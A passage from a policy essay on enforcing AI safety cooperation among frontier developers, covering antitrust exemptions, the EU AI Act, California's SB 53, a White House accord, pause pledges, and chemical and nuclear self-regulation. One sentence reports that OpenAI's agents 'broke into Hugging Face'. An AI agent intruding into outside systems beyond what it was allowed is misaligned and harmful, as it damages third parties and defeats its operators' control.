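Amodei anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

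The administration's phrase refers to a business "moat", which protects a company from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading firms that agree to slow down may also be agreeing, in effect, to stay in the lead, and they would decide what counts as safe. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

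The best evidence on the other side is that developers already avoid some collaboration. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter the copying of their models, because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by people who advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, adds that employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' caution as a main reason for not collaborating more. Both accounts come from people who want the law changed, and legal caution is also a convenient excuse for a firm that doesn't want to share. Still, copying costs the Forum's members money, so they have little reason to invent an obstacle to stopping it.

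The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would let companies exchange information and "assistance" to deal with six kinds of serious AI risk, including help with biological weapons and the loss of human control. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, which is roughly what a testing consortium would pool. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were worried about and what they planned to restrict. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for safety.

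The bill would do much less for sanctions. Its protection for sharing does not extend to boycotts, so ordinary law would apply to members that jointly cut off a defector. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall, and denying a developer safety findings might do that. A penalty for releasing a model too early might be better protected, because the boycott clause applies only to the part of the bill on sharing, not the part on agreed delays. No court has tested this reading of the text.

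Schiff and Banks introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House received a companion bill the same day. AIP's page on the Senate version, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, lists no further action. Google supports the bill, according to the announcement from Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). There have also been attempts to use larger bills instead. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

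Many antitrust specialists think Congress should not change the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another worried that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, other social goals would soon be offered as excuses too.

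Guidance would be quicker than a statute, and it could help fill the gap the agencies left when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. (Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against withdrawing them.) But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, as Just Security points out, and the plaintiffs who sued in September were private. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. This often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but fast enough for a consortium's charter.

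The specialists seem to be right about shared testing, which existing law can probably accommodate, but a slowdown strong enough to matter probably needs legislation. Neither side offers much on sanctions, so developers would have to rely on careful contracts.

### Can the state do the punishing?

If a government punishes defectors, no member has to pay for the punishment or risk a boycott claim, so the second-order free-rider problem largely disappears. Governments can also impose much larger fines than a contract could.

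Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

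The size of a fine matters when members are racing. In the earlier example of a $1 billion prize, a member gained by skipping an agreed test if that raised its chance of winning by more than 0.75 percentage points. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would raise that threshold to only 0.85 points. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, an equally certain fine of 3% of revenue, or $300 million, would raise it to about 31 points. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the threshold would be less than 4 points.

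Both laws punish a developer for neglecting its own duties, but neither requires it to help others, so a firm could comply with EU and California rules while contributing nothing to a consortium. The laws could still help indirectly. If every developer has to run certain tests anyway, sharing them saves each one money, which raises r. A developer could also write its consortium duties into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California might then be able to punish a breach of those duties, though the firm could avoid this by changing the framework and publishing a reason.

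The US federal government has shown that it can impose a severe penalty quickly. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and kept them in place for 18 days. It did this because of what the models could do, not because of free riding. Because a government has aims of its own, members might hesitate to report a partner to an authority that could shut down the partner's main product.

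Congress may add to these powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53. President Trump opposes such legislation, and federal policy still relies on promises.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House at the end of September 2026. They promised outside audits, a board committee to review progress, and internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the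 FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with wrongdoers, but he left out the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving the public.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan lists. By 31 December, each company is to have a team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor under contract, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

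These promises are a sensible start because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so detection errors should be rare. But the companies haven't agreed when the audits must finish, and a firm could meet every deadline with an undemanding auditor. Under the accord, each company looks after its own models, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence of whether these firms would contribute to a common pool. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. That may be right, but there is no record to judge it by until January.

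### How earlier AI promises fared

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

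These figures somewhat understate compliance, because a company that protected its weights well but didn't talk about it would also have scored badly. Companies did quite a lot of what they had promised without facing any penalty, but some did much more than others. For a consortium, those differences may matter more than the average, since a diligent member won't want to subsidise one that does half as much.

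Promises to pause have held up less well. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did, but a new version dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some companies have made theirs depend on what competitors do.

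A company that rewrites a promise before it has to keep it hasn't technically broken it. A consortium that punishes only breaches couldn't sanction that company, which is a good reason to require a long notice period before members can change their duties or leave. The companies' position also has some merit. In the race models, a developer that pauses alone gives up the prize and barely reduces the danger, so theorists would not expect a promise to pause alone to last. A promise to pause if everyone else does is more stable. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, the companies haven't defined what would trigger a joint pause or who would judge it, and none has committed to move first.

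Competitive pressure also seems to affect ordinary testing. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives called for faster model testing, and that the company did not carry out appropriate security checks. This was months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

AI pacts are too young to show what happens over decades, but two older industries created self-regulatory programs after disasters. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes, in the late 1980s. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania.

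| | Responsible Care in its first decade | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | Visiting teams, including staff from other operators, roughly every two years |
| Who saw the results | Mainly the trade association | The chief executives of the other operators |
| Financial penalty | None | A poor rating could raise insurance costs |
| Last resort | Expulsion, which the association did not use | A federal regulator could shut the plant |
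| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, since most operators had local monopolies |

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care had reduced pollution. They compared toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms, only about 130 of which were members. Members initially polluted more than comparable firms, and after the program started they improved no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without meeting its requirements.

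Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They estimated that membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

INPO's record looks much better. The average American reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It's hard to know how much of this drop INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the federal regulator was also becoming stricter over the same years.

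Comparing INPO with Responsible Care can't tell us whether enforcement or returns made the difference, because INPO had more of both. The usual explanation is that INPO had sanctions and Responsible Care didn't, but the nuclear operators also had more to gain from one another's safety. Joseph Rees's history of INPO (1994) is called *Hostages of Each Other*, because operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. US law strengthened this shared interest by requiring all of them to help pay for a very large accident at any one plant. In the terms used earlier, r was high, and c, the loss from a rival's gain, was close to zero because the operators rarely competed for customers.

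Comparisons within each industry are more informative. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents instead of pollution and found that the same program, Responsible Care, reduced them by about 69%, with the same lack of penalties. The most likely reason for the difference is that an explosion can destroy the owner's plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Companies apparently followed the codes when doing so benefited them. This supports the idea that returns matter, but the return here is mostly what a firm gains from its own safety, which r includes only as part of the total.

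In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the return stayed the same and enforcement changed. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the chairman and president soon left. The owner had always had as much reason as any other operator to fear an accident, and it had heard its peers' complaints, but neither was enough to bring about change until the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.

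So returns probably explain more about how a typical member behaves, while enforcement explains more about the worst member, whose behavior is what matters for accidents that a single careless firm can cause. AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in that one company's disaster could lead to regulation of all of them, and the chemical companies in how hard they compete. They don't yet have an equivalent of the nuclear insurer, which could charge a careless operator more without a vote by that operator's rivals.
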